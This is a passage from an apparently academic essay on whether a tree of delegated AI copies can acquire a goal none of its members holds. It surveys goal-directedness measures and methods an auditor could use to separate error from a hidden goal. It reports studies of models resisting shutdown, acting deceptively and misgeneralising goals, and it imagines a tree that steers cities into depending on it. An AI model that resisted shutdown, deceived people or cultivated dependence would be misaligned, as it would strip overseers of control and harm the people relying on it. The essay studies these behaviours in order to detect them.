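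A tree with a divergent goal would keep reaching one outcome by different routes, like Bennett's animal seeking food. Pettit (2023) lists such purposive flexibility first among five elements of group agency. If new evidence showed that the ground was unsound, a tree that had simply been wrong would drop the tunnel, while a tree whose goal was to get tunnels built would propose a different route, or perhaps another survey.

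The dilemma alone gives little reason to expect that a goal none of the copies holds would best predict the tree's behaviour. The tree's conclusions depend on how the evidence happens to be distributed among the copies, so across many unrelated questions they should not consistently favour one goal unless something else pushes them in the same direction.

A shared memory could partly explain why a tree seems to have a goal that none of its members holds. Pettit's party treats its old votes as premises for new ones, and a tree that reuses its stored conclusions would do much the same. Suppose it once concluded, against the judgement of every copy it consulted, that a city's transport is safest under a single operator. Later answers about signals, tickets and repairs might all favour that operator, although each member saw only a small question and the conclusion, stored as a fact. From outside,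 the tree would look as if it wanted a monopoly. But the pattern would stop if somebody deleted the stored conclusion, and one would not expect that of a goal.

Splitting questions can also bias a tree consistently in one direction. If a plan depends on ten independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.9, a member who considered the whole plan would give it a 35 per cent chance and reject it. A tree that asks about each condition separately, and counts anything likely as a yes, approves it. The same happens if the tree asks about dangers. Each of the ten is unlikely, so the tree reports none, although there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is real. Such a tree approves plans too readily, especially complicated ones, even though no copy in it favours complicated plans. Members could correct much of this by reporting probabilities instead of a yes or no. Until they did, an observer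 could predict the bias quite well, but the tree would not be looking for ways to make plans more complicated.

Reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, provides a better example of a goal that belongs only to the whole. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses systems with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict how much reward an action will bring, and the actor tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither is trying to maximise the reward itself, but the pair behaves as if it were. If somebody changes what earns a reward, the critic corrects its predictions and the actor's choices follow, so the pair keeps the same goal. Engineers arrange this deliberately, but in a tree of copies it would have to come about without any member intending it.

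## Measuring whether a goal predicts behaviour

A tree with millions of messages is too complex to reason about in one's head, unlike the actor and the critic. To decide whether such a tree has a goal that its members lack, one would want a numerical measure of how well the goal predicts the tree's behaviour, and a rule for when a group can count as one agent. Researchers have proposed several such measures for single systems and, more recently, a rule for groups.

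### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice between stances into a calculation. An observer describes a "device" by listing how it reacts to each input, and an "agent" by naming what it tries to achieve. Any system allows both kinds of description, so the calculation compares how probable each kind makes the behaviour that the observer saw. Let A be the probability of that behaviour under the agent descriptions and D its probability under the device descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

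P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is an average over a list of candidate goals. For each goal, we work out the best action at every step and assume that the system takes it, apart from some rate of error. D, the device description, is an average over rules for reacting. A long enough list of reactions can match any behaviour exactly, but there are so many possible lists that each starts with a tiny share of the probability, so D does not always score higher than A.

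In one set of tests, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the candidate goals are to reach one balloon or another. A device needs a reaction for each of 24 situations, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured the device description by more than a hundred million to one. The triangle was still classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach that arriving at all was strong evidence of a goal.

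Two other runs show how much the result depends on which descriptions the observer compares. In one, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation favoured "device" when the goal had to stay fixed, and "agent" when the goal could change. In the other, the triangle moved at random, and the calculation gave "device" a probability of 0.92, although both descriptions predicted its moves poorly. A high posterior means only that one description predicted less badly than the other. The same calculation can compare two rival goals for a tree, but a high posterior for one goal would not show that it predicts the tree's behaviour well.

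### A score for one goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming a particular goal than by guessing. They call the measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. For every average level of success that the system could reach, one then finds the most random way of acting that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the system except that it has the goal and a certain degree of skill. The last step is to take whichever of these predictions fits the actual behaviour best and compare it with a blind guess:

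MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d) − log 1/n ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy (its rule for choosing), and π′ ranges over the predictions. The sum is over the system's decisions, and π′(d) is the probability of choice d under the prediction π′ given what the system had observed. The number of options is n, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also puts the probability at 0.8. With natural logarithms, that prediction's average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. A blind guess between the two directions scores log ½, or about −0.69. The measure is the difference between these scores, 0.19. On this measure, a mouse that always walked to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that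 wandered at random would score zero, and so would one that could not affect whether it got the cheese. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure counts any reliable effect on the outcome, good or bad. One has to check the direction of the effect separately.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function covers. A system that always gives the same answer to the same question gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of giving those answers, much as Dennett's lectern can be predicted by assuming it wants to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. For a tree that advises on public transit, a useful candidate goal would concern a result of the advice, such as who ends up maintaining the trains.

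A search for a divergent goal can be misled, because the goal that best predicts a policy may not be the one it was built to pursue. In one experiment, the researchers computed the best possible policy for reaching a target on a grid of forty squares, treating every target square as equally good, and then repeated this with larger targets. As the target grew, the score for the goal of reaching it fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. They also ran an algorithm that searched for the best-fitting utility function, whose score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest part of the target, so the goal of reaching those few squares predicted its moves better than the goal of reaching the whole target.

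A helpful tree could mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose five designs would suit a city equally well, and the tree always recommends whichever is easiest to explain. A preference for that design would then predict the tree's answers better than a goal of helping the city, and the observer might mistake a habit for a divergent goal. To tell which it was, the observer would have to change the situation so that the usual design was bad for the city, then see whether the tree still recommended it.

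### What the system would do if the world were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this kind of test into its definition of an agent. It counts a system as an agent if the system would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as any plug, but it fails this test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

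In one thought experiment, a mouse on ice heads right towards some cheese, but slips and ends up on the wrong side a quarter of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped more than half the time, a mouse that knew this would head left to reach the cheese. This change of direction would be good evidence that the mouse wants the cheese and doesn't simply prefer going right.

However, the mouse has to know about the ice. Researchers can make a change before a system settles on its policy, when it can still adapt, or afterwards, when it can't. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so on this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues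 take the same view of most reinforcement learning systems. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally is not.

### One agent in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this approach to groups. Their models describe both what each part of a system does on a given occasion and the rule it follows. A part's context is the set of rules that everything else follows. A part is an agent with a certain utility function if its rule is a best response in every context, meaning that no other rule available to it would bring more utility on average.

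So far the definition admits everything. If a utility function gives the same number to every outcome, all rules are equally good, so whatever rule a part follows is a best response. Ascribing such a utility function to the lectern, or to a tree, can't lead to a false prediction because it predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts after it has observed the same things in both. The lectern fails this test because it stays put in every context. Taken literally, though, the definition still admits a part that changes its behaviour for no reason, because a constant utility function permits that too. Anyone who uses the definition should also check that the utility function rules out some behaviour.

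A group is a collective agent when a simpler model, with one agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what happens when somebody interferes with the system. The comparison needs two translations. One, written τ, turns a detailed record of events into a summary. The other, ω, turns a change to the members' rules, or to the rules of the world around them, into a change to the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

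P(τ(events) after y, in the detailed model) = P(events after ω(y), in the simple model)

To test the simple model, a researcher can change the real system, wait and summarise the result, then translate the same change into the model's terms and read off its prediction. The model passes only if both methods give the same probabilities. The test does not depend on what the members intend or whether they think of themselves as a group.

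### The actor and the critic in numbers

Suppose the actor can press a left or a right button. A lamp then comes on with probability 0.2 after the left button and 0.9 after the right. At first, a reward follows with probability 0.8 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. Then somebody swaps the two reward probabilities, so a reward is more likely when the lamp is off.

| | Light pays | Darkness pays |
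|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction for the left button | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Critic's prediction for the right button | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Actor's choice | Right | Left |

For example, the critic calculates 0.73 by adding 0.9 × 0.8 for a lit lamp to 0.1 × 0.1 for a dark one. The critic's penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and the reward, so it would score just as well with no reward if it had predicted none. The actor aims only for the higher prediction. If somebody swapped the rewards but stopped the critic from revising its predictions, the actor would keep pressing the right button.

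The simple model leaves out the critic and has a single agent that presses whichever button is more likely to bring a reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a valid abstraction whatever the probabilities are, and that its agent is a best responder whose utility is the reward. Their proof covers one decision between two actions, with a critic that predicts perfectly. Real systems of this type make long series of decisions and predict imperfectly, so the single-agent model should be an approximation of them.

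In 2019, according to Kenton and colleagues, Christiano privately used the actor-critic example to question the diagrams that researchers use to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. One apparently reasonable diagram showed only the critic making decisions, and it wrongly implied that the system was not trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues answer that the actor should also appear as an agent. They also suggest the single-agent diagram as a coarser alternative, but do not show why it is legitimate. Even with both agents in the diagram, examining their incentives separately does not reveal what they do together. An auditor who checked the members of a tree individually could likewise miss what they do together.

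A shared goal isn't enough to make a group into an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same payoff. They each get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to choose 0, each does best to choose 0 too, and they keep getting 1. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 for both, so modelling the pair as a single agent gives the wrong prediction. The pair does become a collective agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will respond sensibly. Copies of one person may be good at this, since each knows how the other thinks. Still, the members of a tree could all want to help and yet coordinate too poorly to act like one helpful agent. That failure would not give the tree a different goal.

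### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their countries pollute. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and is harmed by the world total. The researchers then made pollution less attractive to some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new outcome to see whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict it.

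The researchers gave each country a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences change the countries' preferences, and tested it on another 500. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the outcome for unchanged preferences.

They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments remove any reason to lie, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country follows its median voter. Under random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants. The errors below are averages summed over the five countries.

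| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with one agent per country | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | fell by 95.0% |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | fell by 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | rose by 9.3% |

The VCG result was certain in advance, apart from errors in learning the translation, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the researchers had assumed for the country. The median voting result is more informative, because nobody had shown that a country with a median voter would behave like one agent of this kind, and it very nearly does. The failure under random dictator is harder to interpret, because the countries may not have behaved like agents of the assumed form, or the network may have failed to learn a translation that exists.

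The citizens were the same under all three rules, so whether a country resembled an agent depended on how it combined their wishes. This fits Christiano's view that the success of amplification depends on how one combines the copies. The study is less useful for showing whether a group's goal can diverge from its members' goals. A country under VCG acted to maximise the sum of its citizens' utilities. Perhaps no single citizen had exactly that utility function, but it was built from theirs, and the simulation could not have produced a country that pursued something its citizens did not care about.

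### What a fixed policy rules out

If there are conditions under which groups become agents, there should also be conditions under which they can't. Jørgensen and colleagues offer one such result, Proposition 16, as a first example. It concerns a decision-maker in the simple model, which we can call S. The simple model must be a strong abstraction, meaning that for every way of setting the rules in it, some change to the detailed system would have that effect. The proposition then has two conditions:

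- (i) The summary never merges different values of the things that S responds to. Two situations that differ in the detailed model still differ in the simple one.
- (ii) The detailed rules that make up S are fixed. They stay the same whatever rules the rest of the system follows.

If both hold, S is not a non-trivial agent, whatever utility function one tries.

The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each results from some change to the detailed system. The members' rules are fixed, so after either change they respond to the same observations with the same probabilities. The summary keeps different observations apart, so the same is true of S. S therefore behaves identically in any two contexts and fails the definition of a non-trivial agent.

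Condition (i) excludes apparent changes in behaviour that come only from how the summary records questions. Suppose a member always answers yes to questions about buses and no to questions about trams, and the summary records both as "a transit question". If nine in ten questions are about buses, S appears to say yes 90 per cent of the time. If nine in ten are about trams, S appears to say yes 10 per cent of the time. The change in the mix makes S look as though it has adapted, even though the member still answers each kind of question the same way.

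Suppose a tree's members are copies of one frozen model with fixed instructions. Trams start to break down unless the tree itself looks after them, but nobody tells the tree, so its members answer every question with the same probabilities as before. Condition (ii) therefore holds, and in any strong abstraction that also meets condition (i), the tree is not a non-trivial agent. If the tree has a shared memory, the proposition applies only if the summary also distinguishes between the memory's different contents.

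The proposition applies to every goal, including helping. A frozen tree that gave excellent advice would also fail to be a non-trivial agent, as would each of its frozen members considered alone. The proposition therefore can't distinguish a tree that has preserved its members' intentions from one that hasn't.

A frozen tree can also still search, because a fixed policy may use a long and clever process to get from questions to answers. A chess program's code does not change during a game, yet the program examines thousands of positions and chooses its move to suit the board. Dennett's reasons for treating it as wanting to win still apply. Orseau and colleagues give a more extreme example, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even when it goes straight from a position to a move without looking ahead, and describing it as wanting to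 win is far shorter than listing its parameters. The mouse that always walks to the cheese also follows a fixed policy, and MEG gives that policy the highest possible score.

With enough subcalls, a frozen tree can run any program, including one that searches for transit plans that would make cities depend on the tree. If a city mentions in its question that the ground is unsound, the tree can find another plan that would have the same effect. In these models, the city's remark is a new observation and does not change the tree's rules, but the harm would be the same however one described it.

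When a system can read, the line between its observations and its policy is unclear. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when told, in ordinary language, that their actions now have different effects. One can tell a copy of a language model the same thing. A modeller could then say that the copy has adapted its policy, or that it has applied an unchanged policy to a longer question. Proposition 16 applies only if the policy counts as unchanged. The proof is not in doubt, but applying it to trees is an inference that depends on such modelling choices.

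A tree still in training may break condition (ii), since its members' policies change. The proposition then gives no assurance, but this does not mean that the tree will become an agent. The outcome would depend largely on what the training responds to. In distillation, a change in how trams behave would affect the new model only if it first changed the tree's answers, for instance because a person noticed the breakdowns and told the tree. If developers instead rewarded the tree for how satisfied cities said they were, training would reinforce anything the tree did that raised reported satisfaction, whether or not a member had thought of it. If the developers then froze the tree, it would keep any habits it had learned this way.

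We can't yet say much more about the training itself. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that their models describe systems that have reached equilibrium. Agents that learn together may cycle without ever settling.

### The observer's share

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. According to the paper, a score like MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, and whoever built the model had already decided what counts as a goal and as an agent. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it may want the cheese now or be content to claim it for later. One can always make the goal more specific, and the mouse's path across the grid doesn't determine how specific it should be.

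The measures also assume a single agent in surroundings that do not react to it. If two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is less of a problem for weak HCH than for strong HCH, where members can message each other freely.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows mathematically that an observer can interpret every system as acting on some goal and some beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial, and that several interpretations usually fit. The formalism ascribes goals and beliefs together. A tree that keeps recommending trams might want trams, or it might want good transport and wrongly believe that trams are cheap.

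In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) consider how much more likely a policy is if someone draws a goal at random and then finds a good policy for it than if they draw the policy itself at random. To estimate something similar for language models, they trained a classifier on activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. The classifier could distinguish models that had learned from feedback on one randomly chosen word in a passage from models that had learned from feedback on every word, but this falls short of detecting goals.

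Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network can reveal its goal, because different networks can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. They trained up to a thousand small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. They did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the method, because they examined parameters rather than the activations Xu and Rivera used.

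Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by combining both kinds of evidence. They asked a language model to find its way to a goal square on a grid. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference to how well the model did, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But when the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The researchers could also recover from the model's activations a rough map of where it took itself and the goal to be, and its moves broadly agreed with that map. At least in grid tasks, such a map lets researchers begin to separate what a system wants from what it believes.

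Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures may be useful in practice if people state their assumptions. Another point in the measures' favour is that the observer chooses which goal to test and which outcomes to record, but not the resulting score. Jørgensen and colleagues decided what form a country's utility should take. For random dictator, they also supplied an estimate of one quantity in that utility to give the model a better chance, but the model still predicted worse than the baseline. Similarly, anyone may look for bars in Dennett's barred pictures, but whether assuming bars shortens the description depends on the dots.

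Experiments can also address much of the worry about the mouse. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still goes to the cheese. If no possible change would distinguish two goals, they lead to the same behaviour in every situation, so people who rely on a tree would lose nothing by confusing them.

The objection still applies to goals that nobody tests. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may score misleadingly low if it aims at something the researchers did not think to measure. A tree could score close to zero on every goal in an auditor's list while reliably steering cities towards something that isn't on it.

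## Telling a new goal from error, a distorted subtask or a corrupted member

Suppose twenty cities have asked a tree for advice on public transit, and eighteen now depend on it to keep their trains running. An auditor finds that the goal of making cities depend on the tree fits this record well. A more ordinary cause, such as an out-of-date price list or a badly worded subquestion, might fit it too. The auditor has to rule out such causes and decide what it would mean for no member of the tree to have the goal.

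### What it means to hold a goal

The final aim of the member that looks into maintenance is to help the member that asked. Its local task is to find the design that will break down least often. There is also what it would endorse if it saw the whole tree and had time to think.

It makes more sense to count a member's local task among its goals than to count only its final aim. If only final aims counted, nearly every mishap in delegation would produce a goal that nobody held, because well-meaning members all have the same final aim. A member that reduced breakdowns by ruinous means would then not hold the goal of reducing breakdowns, even though that goal was written in its instructions.

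Endorsing a goal on reflection should not count as holding it, because the endorsement concerns what a member would think after seeing far more than it saw. The verdict may also depend on how the member is asked. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a study of why AI systems misbehave, includes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When the researchers asked the model about its action in the same session, it called the action legitimate 80 per cent of the time. When they asked after showing it the full record from outside the session, it never did. If members are this changeable, we can't use their later opinions to determine which goals they held while they were working. A goal that every member would endorse can therefore still be one that none of them held, though it would be less worrying than most.

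A goal G is then a divergent goal of a tree if it meets three conditions:

1. G predicts the tree's answers better than any rival explanation does, and continues to do so when circumstances change.
2. No member, including the root, has G as its final aim.
3. No member has G as its local task.

If G and a member's task would call for the same results in every situation, the member holds G, even if the two are worded differently.

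### Who wanted the views

In the YouTube example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the operator wants more revenue. Some members, the planners, propose getting more views, presumably to bring in more advertising. Others, the counters, then count every view three times. For a million views, the operator sees a count of three million, but YouTube earns no extra revenue.

The goal that best fits this result is a higher recorded view count. The operator does not hold it, and neither do the planners, who wanted people to watch more videos. The counters hold it, but only as a local task, since their final aim was to help the planners. They would probably drop it if somebody told them about the advertising. The tree in this example therefore has no divergent goal. The *FAQ* describes the result as misaligned optimisation, which is fair, but an auditor could find where it began by reading the counters'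 instructions.

A means can also become an end inside a single trained system, where there are no instructions to read. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to open chests in a maze. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding more keys let the agent earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

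With a small change to the YouTube example, no member has the goal of making the view count high. Suppose the site keeps three logs of the same million views, and the tree asks three members to add any views missing from the total. Each member checks one log, sees that nobody has added its views yet, and adds them. The total is again three million, but each member was trying to make it accurate.

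This may still be only an accident. To find out, the auditor could delete two of the logs. If it was an accident, the total would go back to a million and stay there. But if the tree kept finding other ways to inflate the number, such as counting videos that start playing by themselves, and still no member was aiming at a high number, a high view count would be a divergent goal.

### Five explanations of the same record

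Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a record of what a system did supports claims only about its behaviour, and that researchers have to intervene on the system and test other explanations before making claims about its objective. *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action may come from simple confusion. There are at least five explanations for the eighteen dependent cities, and each suggests a different intervention.

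| Explanation | What might have happened | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The tree's price list doubles the true cost of outside repair firms | Correct the prices |
| A subtask taken too literally | A member with the job of minimising breakdowns chose designs that only the tree can monitor | Say in the root question, and in the subquestions, that cities must be able to run their own trains |
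| A corrupted member | One member read an argument for making cities dependent and acted on it | Replace it with a fresh copy that has not read the argument |
| A bias that all the copies share | The person they imitate trusts automation too much | Use copies of somebody else |
| A goal of the whole tree | The members' separate choices keep adding up to dependence | Change which designs make a city dependent |

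If the cause is an error, a distorted subtask, a corrupted member or a bias, fixing it should end the dependence. If the whole tree has the goal, the dependence should return by another route.

Some errors are random, and the auditor can remove most of those by asking repeatedly. The *FAQ* includes a similar idea, called reliability amplification, in which several copies that are each right perhaps 80 per cent of the time combine into a group that is right much more often. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven such copies will be right about 99 per cent of the time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a system's error into two parts:

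error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers collected 320 answers to each of a set of hard science questions from the language model o4-mini, then averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, but bias stayed the same. So a dependence that survives averaging is not bad luck. It could still be a mistake, because copies that read the same wrong price list will make the same mistake.

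The auditor should average the results of the advice, not the advice itself. A tree with a goal might recommend trams to one city and ferries to another. It would look erratic to anyone who compared only the designs, even if every design left its city dependent.

Hägele and colleagues also found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. A big tree takes many steps, so this is some reason to suspect error first. But *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the researchers switch between a technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning of the word. The objection seems right, and it matters here because a tree that always gives the same wrong answer to a question has no variance but need not have a goal.

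As in the tunnel example, correcting a fact affects a mistaken tree and a misdirected one differently. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a better model of the world should make a system less incompetent, but a system planning towards the wrong goal may pursue it more competently. Suppose somebody tells the tree what outside repairs really cost. If it had been wrong about prices, it would start to recommend those repairs, but if it had the goal of dependence, it would look for a design that outside firms could not repair at any price.

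The auditor also has to rule out incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines a system as having learned the wrong goal only if it was capable of achieving the intended one, so the auditor should check that the tree can design a system that a city could run alone. Langosco and colleagues used the comparison between agents and devices to make the same distinction on a small grid. One policy kept going to the place where its target had been during training, and the calculation gave a probability of more than 0.99 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability of being an agent was 0.07. They warn, however, that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into this framework.

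### Rewording the question and swapping a member

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used rewording to examine reports that language models resist being switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems in a simulated computer environment. The third problem came with a notice that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes with each version of the instructions and counted how often the model went straight on to ask for the next problem.

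| What the model read before it started | Went straight on |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying with the shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The model had taken its task too literally, like the counters at YouTube. Its written reasoning in the failed episodes was about finishing the maths or saving its work. A wish to survive would fit the first result quite well, but a model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted most when it read about its replacement, and this one did not resist at all.

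*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which the wording also mattered but clearer instructions did not always end the resistance. One reader of the Google DeepMind study fairly objected that the model may have realised that staying on would help it finish, but given more weight to a clear instruction. Similarly, if the tree stops making cities dependent as soon as the root question forbids it, dependence was not an overriding goal, but the tree might still drift towards it when nobody has forbidden it.

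Swapping a member requires similar care, because the new copy must not inherit what corrupted the old one. *Why Did My Model Do That?* traced deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its record. A new copy given the old member's notes might do the same. A persuasive message may also have reached several members, in which case replacing one would change little.

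Even a successful swap does not prove that the old member held the goal. It may have contributed a necessary step without holding the goal, like one of the three members who each added a log. To check, the auditor could ask the old member unrelated questions and see whether it still steers towards dependence. *Why Did My Model Do That?* found that changing the instructions or the surroundings was the most effective way to test an explanation, but warned that it can be hard to know what a change has altered.

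Swapping one copy for another won't remove a bias that all the copies share. The simplest check is to ask a single copy, working alone, some of the cities' questions. If it also prefers automated systems, the tree probably inherited the preference from the copies. Using copies of a different person is a stronger test, but it could miss a bias that most people share.

### Changing what the goal requires

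The final test for a goal of the whole tree should separate that goal from others that would have produced the same record. Langosco and colleagues had this problem with another agent, which they trained on a video game. Its reward was a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

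This agent had an actor and a critic that had learned different goals, unlike the idealised pair whose joint behaviour follows the reward. The actor's goal was to move right, while the critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, and neither had the goal of collecting the coin. The agent's behaviour followed the actor's goal, so moving right was a goal of one part as well as of the whole.

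To test whether the transit tree is pursuing dependence or just high scores, the auditor could change what earns a high score. Suppose the root chooses between designs by their predicted reliability, and the designs that the tree maintains are the most reliable. The auditor then tells the root to score designs by how easily a city's own staff could repair them. If the tree was pursuing high scores, the dependence should disappear, and the tree may start to exploit the new score, perhaps by recommending trams so basic that nobody rides them. If it was pursuing dependence, it should find a kind that the new score allows, such as trams that are easy to repair but need parts that only the tree can order.

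Like the mouse on the ice, the tree has to know about the change before it can adapt. A goal that fits the tree's past answers well must still pass this test, because a method that uses only past behaviour could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent, as Kenton and colleagues point out.

### Eighteen cities out of twenty

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how little a good fit can prove. Let G be the goal of making cities depend on the tree, and suppose that G predicts the tree's choice for each city with probability 0.9. The rival explanation is that the tree means well but often makes mistakes. On that explanation, each city has a 0.6 chance of becoming dependent, because designs that the tree looks after are sometimes a reasonable choice and sometimes an easy mistake. Eighteen of the twenty cities became dependent. If the cities are independent of one another, the evidence favours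 G by

(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁸ × (0.1 / 0.4)² ≈ 1,478 × 0.0625 ≈ 92 to 1

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so this is about 6.5 bits.

G is a more complicated explanation, because nobody built the tree to make cities dependent, so even evidence that looks this strong may not be enough. In the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues assign a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a description that is ℓ bits long. If G takes 10 bits more than its rival, it starts at a disadvantage of 1,024 to 1. After all twenty cities, the odds are still about 11 to 1 against it.

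The result also depends on how the auditor classifies the cities. If the auditor counts one fewer city as dependent, the evidence for G falls from 92:1 to about 15:1, and with two fewer it is less than 3:1. Such judgements can vary a lot. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of language model answers with several automated judges and cut-off rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

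More cities of the same kind would eventually overcome the penalty. If 36 out of 40 became dependent, they would provide about 13 bits of evidence, and the odds would be 8 to 1 in favour of G. But this would count against only the explanation that gives each city a 0.6 chance of becoming dependent. Suppose the real cause is that every copy trusts automation too much, and that this bias also predicts dependence with probability 0.9. Every city then fits both explanations equally well, so asking about a thousand more would not help the auditor learn which is right.

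The auditor needs cities for which the explanations disagree. Perhaps some cities could run the automated design alone but would be left dependent by an old-fashioned one. If the old-fashioned design has a probability of 0.9 under G and 0.1 under the bias, each such city that gets it multiplies the odds in favour of G by nine. Four in a row would favour G by 6,561 to 1, or nearly 13 bits, which is enough to outweigh the same 10-bit penalty that a thousand ordinary cities could not. G counts as a goal of the tree only if it keeps predicting the answers when circumstances change, beyond fitting the answers that suggested it.

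Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even this has a limit. They describe behaviour as the product of a goal R and a planner p, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. In particular, an agent that wants the exact opposite of R, and plans in exactly the opposite way, behaves identically:

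(−p)(−R) = p(R)

For any tree that tries to help but makes mistakes, we can describe another that tries to do harm but fails. The two behave identically in every possible situation, so no experiment on their behaviour can tell them apart. A penalty for complexity cannot either, because their descriptions are about equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they cannot get from observation alone.

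An auditor of a tree has an advantage over someone studying a single mind, because the auditor can also test the members. The auditor can give one copy questions with known answers, measure how often it goes wrong and in which direction, and use the results to estimate how often a well-meaning tree would make cities dependent. This estimate relies on the modest assumption that the tree's mistakes come from its members' mistakes and the known effects of splitting questions.

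The auditor should make the estimate before looking at the tree's record. An auditor who can invent a new kind of mistake after every bad answer can always claim that the tree's intentions are good. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers say what evidence would prove their explanation wrong. Here, the auditor would write down the expected rate of mistakes, the predictions for the changed cases and G before asking the tree about another city.

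## How sensible subquestions can add up to an unintended search

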